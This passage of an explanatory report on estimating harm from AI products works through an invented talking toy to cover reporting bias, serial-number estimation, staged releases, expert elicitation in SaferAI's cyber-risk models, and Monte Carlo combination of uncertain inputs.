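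The expected harm count falls much further, from 631 a year to 7. Nearly all of the 631 came from the possibility that the toy was both dangerous and popular, and a year without reports practically rules that out. The lack of reports is therefore strong evidence that the total harm is low, even though it is only weak evidence that the toy is safe.

By the rule of three, the assessor can be 95% confident that the expected number of reports was below 3. Dividing by the reporting probability gives

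upper bound on the expected harm count = 3 / reporting probability

which is 300 a year at 1%. This bound does not contain N, so it holds whether the toy sold well or badly. For fewer than 60,000 toys, the tests give a lower bound, but for 500,000 toys the tests alone allow 2,500 harms a year. An assessor with no sales figure could use the 300.

However, the bound is only as good as the reporting probability. The next table repeats the calculation with lower values.

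| Reporting probability | Chance that the toy is at the bound | Expected harms a year | Upper bound on the harm count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28% | 7 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 35% | 75 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 47% | 522 | 30,000 |

If the probability that a harm gets reported is 0.01%, a lack of reports is almost no evidence that the harm rate is low. A probability that low is conceivable for a talking toy, because a parent whose child climbs onto the roof may never learn that the toy suggested it. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a meeting of 36 experts, warns that voluntary reporting can systematically miss serious harms because organisations fear lawsuits and bad publicity. It adds that incidents surface mainly through journalism, social media and litigation, and that investigators often cannot tell which AI system was involved. It does not estimate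 what share of harms get reported.

An assessor cannot learn the reporting probability from the lack of reports either. Marchand and Jones (2026), in *On the Bayesian analysis of a non-identifiable binomial model*, analyse a count whose probability is the product of two unknown probabilities. For the toy, these could be the chance that it causes harm in a year and the chance that someone reports the harm. Under independent uniform priors, after n toys have produced no reports, the posterior mean of each probability is roughly

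1 / (ln n + 0.58)

The estimate of each probability is 0.11 if 5,000 toys are in use without a report, and 0.07 if 500,000 are. That is a drop of only about a third for a hundred times as many toys. The mean of the two probabilities' product falls almost a hundredfold, from about 0.00018 to 0.0000019. The data show that reported harms are rare, but not whether the toys seldom cause harm or people seldom report it.

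### Ways to estimate the number in use

The assessor therefore needs evidence about N that does not come from injuries. The best evidence is usually a count by the company that runs the product. Companies that run large chatbots often publish such counts. AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported the company's figure in July. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item relaying Bloomberg, reported that by December ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, including over 100 million who paid. The weekly figure in February was 900 million. Using February's figure in December would have given an estimate about 25% too low, which is a small error compared with the hundredfold range in the toy example.

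Exposure depends on how much each person uses the product as well as on the number of users. Someone who asks ChatGPT one question a week counts as one weekly user, and so does someone who talks to it for hours. If one conversation in a million contained a dangerous answer, 1.2 billion users would receive 1,200 such answers a week if each had one conversation, and 12,000 if each had ten. Companies also have reasons to choose measures that make the number look large, as when a chatbot company seeks investors, or small, as when a toy manufacturer faces a recall.

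To calculate the harm count, the assessor needs only the total number of conversations, not N and exposure separately. A toy that sends every remark to a language model on a server leaves a record of that total, possibly in the bill the manufacturer pays for the model. The total would also account for toys that sit unused in cupboards, since they add no conversations. But it does not show how many conversations involve provocation or how many last an hour, and the assessor needs both to choose the right failure rate.

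Without the company's help, the assessor has to rely on indirect signs, such as store reviews, which are easy to count. If the invented toy has 200 reviews and between 0.5% and 5% of buyers write one, then 4,000 to 40,000 people bought it. As with injuries, the difficulty is that the count depends on the product of two unknowns, here sales and the share of buyers who write reviews. If sales of a similar toy in the same shop are known, the assessor can use its reviews to estimate that share roughly and improve the sales estimate. Fake reviews would make the estimate too high, and sales through other shops would make it too low.

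An assessor can also take a range directly from comparable products, as Hunte and colleagues did for the untested kettle. But their range, 50,000 to 100,000 units, spans only a factor of two, which seems too narrow for a new product. A kettle from an unknown maker might sell 2,000 units, or it might become the cheapest on a major website and sell many more. The assessor should at least look at how widely sales vary among comparable products, including those that failed and were mostly forgotten, instead of relying on the typical figure.

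### Serial numbers

Serial numbers can narrow the range more than any of these signs. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians used the serial numbers of captured German tanks to estimate how many Germany was producing. If a manufacturer numbers its units 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the assessor has a random sample of k units with highest number m, the usual estimate is

N ≈ m + m/k − 1

The highest number in the sample is usually a little below the true total, and m/k is roughly the average gap between the numbers in the sample. With a sample of one unit, the estimate is just under twice that unit's number. Raftery notes that Jeffreys reached a similar answer for a traveller who sees one numbered bus in an unfamiliar town and wants to guess how many bus lines the town has.

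Suppose the assessor sees five toys, and the highest serial number is 41,000. The estimate is 41,000 + 8,200 − 1, or about 49,000 toys. For an upper bound, the assessor finds the N at which five random toys would all have numbers of 41,000 or lower only 5% of the time:

(41,000 / N)^5 = 0.05

This gives N of about 75,000. The assessor also knows that N is at least 41,000, so five toys are enough to narrow the range for N from a factor of one hundred to less than a factor of two. At the upper bound on the failure rate, the expected harm count is between about 205 and 375 a year. Injury reports could not narrow N in this way, because the number of reports also depends on the harm rate.

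The formula requires a random sample, but five toys from one shop probably came from the same box. Their serial numbers would be close together, so the estimate could be far too low if the factory had since made many more. Photographs of labels from owners in different places would make a better sample. Some manufacturers start each batch at a new number, skip numbers or give devices random identifiers, which makes the formula useless. Even a correct estimate is of the number of toys made, including those in warehouses and landfill. Software has no serial numbers unless each installation receives one.

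### Models that anyone can download

Counting copies is even harder for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use "is hard to track". Smalley (2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor, as the report's main examples.

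Neither payments nor downloads measure exposure. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, or about 29 million a year. Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so a developer could earn nothing while its model served millions of people.

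One download might therefore support 29 million exchanges, and another might support none. DoorDash said it had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers and had approved and deployed 25 families of them. An engineer who tries a model and deletes it adds as much to the download count as a company that offers it to every customer. Users can also share copies of a model with each other without adding to the count.

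Airbnb evidently knows how many exchanges its assistant handles. To estimate the exposure of a downloadable model, someone would have to add up such figures from every business that runs it, and a developer that receives no traffic from those businesses has no direct way to do this. If the invented toy's manufacturer runs a downloaded model on its own server, the model's developer may not know that the toy exists, but the manufacturer can still count the toys that connect.

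Public registers could help find the businesses. The Future Society recommends that governments require companies to register AI systems in high-stakes domains, with details such as the developer, the intended use, the known limitations and any changes to the system. The recommended details do not include the number of copies or users. An assessor with such a register would know whom to ask, but would still have to ask for these numbers.

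### Choosing the volume by releasing in stages

Before a general release, a regulator or manufacturer can choose N instead of estimating it. If the regulator will accept an expected 5 harms a year and the upper bound on the harm rate is 0.005 per toy, the manufacturer may sell 5/0.005, or 1,000 toys. If those toys have no failures for a while, the bound falls and the manufacturer may sell more.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, work out how much confidence a cautious release of this kind can justify. They study self-driving vehicles and use "mishap" for whichever event the assessor wants to avoid. They calculate the probability of no mishap in a limited amount of future use, rather than a bound on the failure rate. A claim about the next few months is more modest than a bound on a very low failure rate, and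 it may be enough for a decision.

Their simplest model starts with a prior probability that the system has no dangerous faults and so will never cause a mishap. As in conservative Bayesian inference, they assume nothing else about the prior and take the worst case. After a period without mishaps, the guaranteed confidence depends only on the ratio of the future use being assessed to past use. They call the amount of future use that meets a required confidence the "confidence horizon".

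For example, suppose the prior probability of no faults is 90% and the assessor asks about five times as much use as there has been so far. In the worst case, a faulty system had about a 70% chance of getting through the past period. Its chance of getting through that period and five more like it is 0.7^6, or about 12%. The probability of no mishap in the future period is then

(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.12) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.94

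A faulty system with a higher failure rate would probably have failed already, and one with a lower rate would be less likely to cause a future mishap.

Suppose the invented manufacturer sells 1,000 toys to families who agree to let it check their conversations for failures. In six months, the toys hold 100,000 conversations without a failure. The next table applies Bishop and colleagues' multiples for 95% confidence, treating a failure as the mishap.

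| Prior probability of no faults | Further conversations covered | Time with 5,000 toys | Time with 500,000 toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 500,000 | 6 months | 44 hours |
| 82% | 100,000 | 37 days | 9 hours |
| 50% | 20,000 | 7 days | under 2 hours |

The evidence supports confidence for a certain number of conversations, and a larger release reaches that number sooner. If the manufacturer went straight from 1,000 toys to 500,000, the toys would reach even the most confident assessor's limit in less than two days.

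Gradual growth leaves more time. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate and the confidence horizon is k times past use, the horizon in calendar time is √(k + 1) − 1 times the period since production began. For k = 5, one year without a mishap supports confidence in about another year and a half. This holds for any constant production rate. If the factory doubles its rate after five years, the horizon drops from 7.2 years to 5.8, then recovers as the larger fleet accumulates mishap-free use.

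It is hard to justify believing that a talking toy has no faults, and a prior probability of 92% that it has none would be impossible to defend. Bishop and colleagues suggest that a very low failure rate could replace the assumption of no faults, provided that failures at that rate would be negligible over the horizon. For the toy to have at most a 1% chance of failing in 500,000 conversations, its failure rate would have to be below about one in 50 million conversations, and nobody could be 92% sure of that either.

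In the model, confidence also drops to zero after a single mishap. That suits a factory vehicle that should never have an accident, but a toy that has millions of conversations will eventually say something dangerous even if its failure rate is acceptable. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not yet handle cases where the number of mishaps is the concern.

The 100,000 conversations are still useful without the strong prior. If they were independent, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.00003, and the limit of 5 harms a year would allow about 167,000 toys. One failure would raise the bound to about 0.00005 and reduce the number of toys allowed to roughly 105,000. But each family contributed about 100 conversations, and these may be correlated, since a child who never provokes the toy in January may not do so in June either. With a within-family correlation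 of 0.5, the 100,000 conversations give about as much information as 2,000 independent ones. The bound is then 0.0015, and the next stage should have at most 3,300 toys.

Selling to more families for a shorter time would give more information from the same number of conversations, but less about what happens when a child has owned the toy for months. The first buyers may also differ from later ones in ways other than having agreed to monitoring. For example, a toy that starts in specialist shops may reach younger children once supermarkets stock it.

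All of this assumes that the toy stays the same. Bishop and colleagues point out that when a system is updated often, their model applies only between updates, unless the developer can show that each change leaves the system at least as safe. If the manufacturer replaced the toy's language model at the end of the six months, it would still have an accurate count of toys and conversations, but its clean record would come from the old language model.

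## From a bad output to a harmed person, and the full calculation

The invented toy's upper bound of 5 harms per 1,000 toys a year depends on two probabilities that testing the toy's answers cannot measure, because they depend on what people do after the toy speaks. These are the 50% chance that the control stops a failure from causing harm and the 1% chance that an uncontrolled failure hurts somebody.

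### Whether the control acts

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, separate these links from the failure itself:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm | failure, level of automation) × average severity of a harm

They argue that organisations spend too much on reducing failures and too little on reducing the middle term, although halving either halves the expected loss. The formula assumes that harm occurs only after a failure, and that the level of automation does not change how often the system fails.

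If every failure that takes effect causes harm, the middle term is the chance that nobody stops the failure in time. An engineer can then estimate it from how quickly operators detect problems and halt the system. This works for trading software, whose bad orders lose money at once, but not for the toy. Most children who hear a dangerous suggestion will not act on it, so the assessor also needs the 1%.

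Srivastava and Sah illustrate the formula with Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software update. They assume that the firm could have lost at most $500 million and that a failure had a 0.9 chance of causing the loss, and they derive a failure probability of about 0.98. This treats one actual loss as if it were the average loss, so the 0.98 is weak evidence of how often such an update would fail. Their comparison of remedies also depends on assumed values. They chose improved probabilities of 0.15 for better oversight and 0.1 for better testing, which cut the expected loss to $74 million and $45 million respectively.

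Even a correct average for a control can give the wrong harm rate if failures are more common where the control works less well. Suppose the toy's control would stop 54% of failures in short conversations and 14% in long ones. If 90% of conversations are short, the average over conversations is 50%, the value used in the toy's formula. But if 80% of failures happen in long conversations, the control stops only 22% of failures, and the harm rate is about 1.6 times the formula's result.

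### Who is exposed, and how easily they come to harm

The same problem affects the 1% chance of harm. Suppose 5% of children are ten times as likely as the rest to be harmed by a bad output, perhaps because they are younger or more impulsive, and that these children have 30% of all conversations.

| Group | Share of children | Share of conversations | Relative chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily harmed | 5% | 30% | 10 |
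| Others | 95% | 70% | 1 |

The average over children is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.45, and the average over conversations is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7. The second average is the right one because failures happen in conversations. Using the first would understate the harm by a factor of 3.7/1.45, or about 2.6. If the 1% is an average over children, the average over conversations is about 2.6%.

In general, for two quantities X and Y that vary from child to child,

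average of (X × Y) = average of X × average of Y + covariance of X and Y

where the covariance is positive if X and Y tend to be high in the same children. Multiplying averages leaves it out. The error can go either way. If parents watched the easily harmed children closely and these children held only 1% of conversations, averaging over children would overstate the harm by a third. If they held 30% and also provoked the toy so much that their conversations failed twice as often, it would understate the harm about 3.6-fold.

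Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, observe that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between events. A Bayesian network can represent these dependencies through a common cause. For the toy, the assessor would add a variable for the kind of child, with arrows to the number of conversations, the subjects discussed and the chance of harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, suggest doing the same for an attacker's skill, which affects several steps of a cyberattack. (This is Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, a research organisation, not the Murray who reported on toys for PIRG.) Someone has to supply probabilities for the extra variable.

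### Expert judgement in SaferAI's cyber models

If nobody has measured a link, assessors usually ask experts. The most detailed example for AI is a set of nine models of cyberattacks by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies four factors:

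expected damage a year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

This resembles the toy's formula, with attackers in place of toys and attempts in place of conversations. An attack has to get through several steps, such as gaining access to a network and then moving through it, so its chance of success is the product of each step's probability given success in the step before.

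The network represents AI capability with variables for the hardest task that a model can complete on two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. The experts estimate what each factor's value would be if attackers had a model that could complete tasks up to a given difficulty.

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For every question, each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two limits. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop and revised them privately. One scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business, had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates for it.

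This was too much work to repeat eight times. For the other scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the estimates while playing five invented specialists, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates compounds such differences. If three factors were each 70% too low, their product would be 97% too low. The human experts did predict much larger increases in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large.

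The output is a probability distribution for annual damage in dollars, calculated separately for attackers without AI, with the best AI of late 2025, and with AI that could complete all the benchmark tasks. The AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies.

Murray and colleagues attribute this odd result partly to the width of the ranges. The original ranges were wide and lopsided, while the language model often gave narrower, more symmetrical ones, which lowered the mean. The toy's assessor could make the same mistake. If the chance of harm is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%, its mean is 3.7%. Narrowing those values to 0.5%, 1% and 2% keeps the middle value at 1% but lowers the mean to about 1.2%, which cuts the expected harm to about a third.

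The team also looked at how well experts judged their own uncertainty. An expert has reason to give a wider range when their answer is further from the group's. The correlation between range width and distance from the group averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. One expert gave a value three times lower than the figure for attackers without AI, apparently because they overlooked that figure.

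Some evidence suggests that experts notice bad inputs. In their paper on method, Murray and colleagues describe sending a reviewer twelve probabilities, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. The reviewer objected to all three. But this was only one reviewer, checking estimates for attacks without AI. Those estimates are easier to compare with past cases than estimates of a future model's effect. The cyber study advises against using its exact figures for decisions.

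### A network that starts from an intolerable outcome

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, want a network that shows how close the world is to an unacceptable level of risk. They first state that threshold, for example that AI has changed attackers' methods faster than defenders can cope, and then break it into measurable variables. Their example, a small network for phishing, uses variables such as how well AI writes and how well filters screen email to calculate the probability that an employee opens a malicious message.

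Figures from one cited study illustrate how a control would enter such a network. An automated system sent personalised phishing messages, and 54% of recipients clicked, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. A language model used as a detector caught 97.25% of phishing messages. If it screened every message, and the ones it missed were no more persuasive than the rest, the click rate would fall from 54% to about 1.5% (54% × 2.75%). But messages that evade the detector may also be more persuasive, which would make this estimate too low.

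Jackson and colleagues propose combining expert estimates with data by treating each estimate as a number of imaginary observations, with more for a confident expert. Suppose an expert on the toy says that the control stops half of failures, and the assessor gives this the weight of ten observations, five of each outcome. The assessor then stages 20 failures in volunteers' homes, using harmless code words, and the control stops four. The estimate becomes (5 + 4)/(10 + 20), or 30%. The estimated share of failures that the control misses therefore rises from 50% to 70%, which multiplies the estimated harm rate by 1.4.

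The paper is a proposal and reports no elicitation or risk estimate. The finished network would give probabilities for states such as "low", "high" and "intolerable". Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method exists for turning AI evaluation results into the probabilities the network needs. They also warn that industry reports, a major source for the starting values, may exaggerate threats to sell products.

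### Asking experts for the total instead

After SaferAI published its models, a critic asked why the team did not simply describe the AI system to experts and ask how much damage it would do in a year. The critic expected this to be more accurate because experts would consider effects that the multiplication leaves out, such as many more people attempting attacks if they become very profitable, or companies spending more on defence if losses mount. The critic added that agreement on narrow questions can be deceptive, because experts who agree on every factor but not on the total must disagree about how the factors combine, and the organisers have settled that question for them.

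The team replied that its experts had found narrow questions easier to answer, and that some older research also favours breaking a question up. Experts who answer a broad question may each imagine a different attack, so their answers are hard to compare. The total alone also doesn't show which step a defender should strengthen. But the team conceded that combining the narrow answers might lose their extra accuracy. It would like to ask both kinds of question and compare the results, but hasn't yet had the time or money.

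The toy example supports the critic's strong point about combination. Every number in the table of children could be correct, and an assessor who multiplied the averages would still be wrong by a factor of 2.5. But an expert who guessed the total would probably not have done the correct calculation either, and nobody could have found the error by reading the guess. Asking the experts for the total as well would take little effort. If they expected 2 harms per 1,000 toys and the network gave 50, the assessor would know to look for a reason.

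### Updating the estimates in operation

Expert estimates also become outdated as the product and its users change. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a system that would revise such estimates continuously while an AI product is in use. It predicts what the product will do next, compares the prediction with what happens, and uses the differences to update its estimates of the risk from three hidden sources: the training data, the hardware and the model. If the estimated risk from one source exceeds a set limit, the system restricts that component.

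The mathematical guarantees depend on strong conditions, which Banerjee and Raju state. For example, the sources can be told apart only if each leaves a distinguishable trace in the product's behaviour. Another result bounds the probability that the true risk is above its limit. The bound is the sum of two probabilities: that the system's rating is above its own limit, and that the rating looks acceptable while the true risk is not. If these are 3% and 2%, there is at most a 5% chance that the true risk is above its limit. Estimating the 2% requires some way of knowing the true risk.

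For a talking toy, such a system could observe what children say and how the toy answers, so it could track the usage mix and perhaps the failure rate. It could not observe what a child does afterwards, such as climbing onto the roof, so the estimated chance of harm would stay at the experts' value until somebody supplied injury records.

### The toy's whole network

The assessor starts with the upper bound from the toy's 600 clean tests, then applies three factors that raise it. The usage ratio of 6 applies if provocation makes up 20% of real conversations but only 3.3% of tests. The test-to-use gap of 5 is an invented figure, and here it covers only differences in the toy's behaviour because the usage ratio already allows for the change of subjects. The factor of 2.5 corrects for the easily harmed children who talk to the toy most.

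| Input | Factor | Upper bound, harms per 1,000 toys a year |
|---|---|---|
| 600 clean tests | | 5 |
| Usage mix | × 6 | 30 |
| Test-to-use gap | × 5 | 150 |
| Who is exposed | × 2.5 | about 380 |

With 5,000 toys in use, 380 per 1,000 means 1,900 harms a year. With 500,000 toys, it means 190,000.

If every input is within its bound, the true harm rate must be lower than this figure. But the inputs together imply that, before the last correction, the toy fails in 15% of all real conversations (0.005 × 6 × 5). The usage ratio reaches 6 only if all the failures occur during provocation, so the toy would have to give a dangerous answer in three-quarters of provocative conversations and never in any other. Such a toy is implausible, and a parent who listened for an afternoon might notice the failures. A toy that never fails would also get 380 if it had the same test record and the assessor had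 the same doubts, so the figure cannot help a regulator tell good toys from bad ones.

The lack of injury reports may also contradict it. If 1% of harms reached the assessor, 1,900 harms would produce about 19 reports, and a year with none would be almost impossible. If only 0.01% did, there would be an 83% chance of a year with no reports.

Although 380 is so high, the formal guarantee behind it is weaker than 95%. Suppose that the values for the failure rate, the usage ratio and the gap are each 95% upper bounds. Each has up to a 5% chance of being too low, and in the worst case these errors never coincide. The chance that all three bounds hold is then only

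1 − 0.05 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 85%

If the errors were independent, the chance that all three bounds hold would be 0.95³, or about 86%. To guarantee 95% for the three together, the assessor would need a 98.3% bound on each, which would raise the bound based only on the tests from 5 to 6.8. The true confidence in 380 is probably far above 85%, because one input can exceed its bound while the others are low enough to make up for it. Calculating that confidence requires a distribution for each input.

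### Sampling all the inputs together

Monte Carlo sampling draws one value for each input from these distributions, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. The results form a distribution for the harm rate, and its 95th percentile is the upper bound.

For the toy, let the failure rate have the posterior that follows from the uniform prior. The other two distributions are invented:

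| Probability | Factor for usage mix | Test-to-use gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 40% | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 6 | 5 |

The 95% upper bounds on these two factors are still 6 and 5, because the smaller values account for only 90% of the probability. The exposure correction stays fixed at 3.7/1.45. Usage mix and gap have only nine combinations, so we can calculate the result exactly.

The mean is about 15 harms per 1,000 toys a year, and the 95% upper bound is 53. That bound is about a seventh of the stacked figure of 380, although each input has the same bound as before. Reaching 380 would require the worst usage mix, the worst gap and a failure rate near the top of its range. The first two have a 1% chance of occurring together, and the chance of exceeding 380 is about 1 in 2,000.

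The lower figure depends on assumptions that the stacked bound did not need. The assessor had to assign a probability to each value, and no data supports the 50% chance that children's choice of subjects makes no difference. The calculation also treats the inputs as independent. If the toy behaves worst in the same homes where children provoke it most, the two factors may be high together. In the extreme case, where the usage factor is 6 whenever the gap is 5 and their lower values are also paired, the 95% bound rises from 53 to 93 and the mean from 15 to 22.

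This problem arises with the experts' opinions in SaferAI's cyber models. An expert who thinks AI is very useful to attackers tends to give high values for every factor. Murray and colleagues therefore draw all the values in each round from the same expert. Suppose one expert gives 1 for each of two factors and another gives 4 for each. Drawing both values from the same expert gives a product of 1 or 16, with a mean of 8.5. Drawing each value separately could also give a product of 4, which would lower the mean to 6.25.

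This preserves the links between one person's estimates, but it doesn't capture how the real quantities affect each other. For example, the cyber models still leave out the likely increase in criminals attempting an attack if it succeeds more often. Murray and colleagues mention copulas, functions that join separate distributions with a chosen degree of dependence, as a possible remedy, but left them out for simplicity. The experts would also have to guess the degree of dependence.

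### Which new evidence would help most

An assessor can rerun the calculation with hypothetical results to see which measurement is worth paying for. The next table shows the calculated harms per 1,000 toys a year for various favorable results.

| New evidence | Stacked bound | 95% bound from sampling | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 380 | 53 | 15 |
| 600 more clean tests, same proportions | 190 | 27 | 7 |
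| Usage mix turns out to match the tests | 64 | 26 | 8 |
| No test-to-use gap | 76 | 28 | 8 |
| 300 clean conversations recorded in homes | 25 | 13 | 4 |
| Exact number of toys in use | 380 | 53 | 15 |

Measuring the usage mix could lower the stacked bound by a factor of 6, while running 600 more tests would lower it by a factor of 2. The two are about equally useful when judged by the sampled results, because the sampling already gave the factor of 6 only a 10% chance, so ruling it out changes less.

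Measuring the mix could also raise the mean, from 15 to 46 if it confirmed the factor of 6. As shown earlier, 100 more clean conversations on provocation alone would cancel that factor. The stacked bound would then fall to 64 after about 17 hours of testing, compared with 100 hours for the 600 general tests.

The 300 recordings help most because they bound the failure rate in use directly, which bypasses two of the uncertain inputs. Children choose the subjects, and the toy behaves as it does at home. Under the invented distributions, 300 clean recordings are about as likely as 600 more clean tests (46% and 50%), so the advantage does not come from assuming a luckier result. The calculation assumes one conversation from each of 300 typical families.

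Learning the exact number of toys in use would not change the estimated harm rate, but it would narrow the estimated harm count, which at the mean rate ranges from about 70 a year with 5,000 toys to about 7,000 with 500,000. This number may also be the easiest evidence in the table to get, if one phone call to the manufacturer is enough.

None of this evidence would change the recall decision described earlier. Without fixed costs, that recall is worthwhile above 1.5 harms per 1,000 toys, and the lowest mean in the table is 4. Clean laboratory tests alone would bring the mean below 1.5 only after a total of nearly 6,000.
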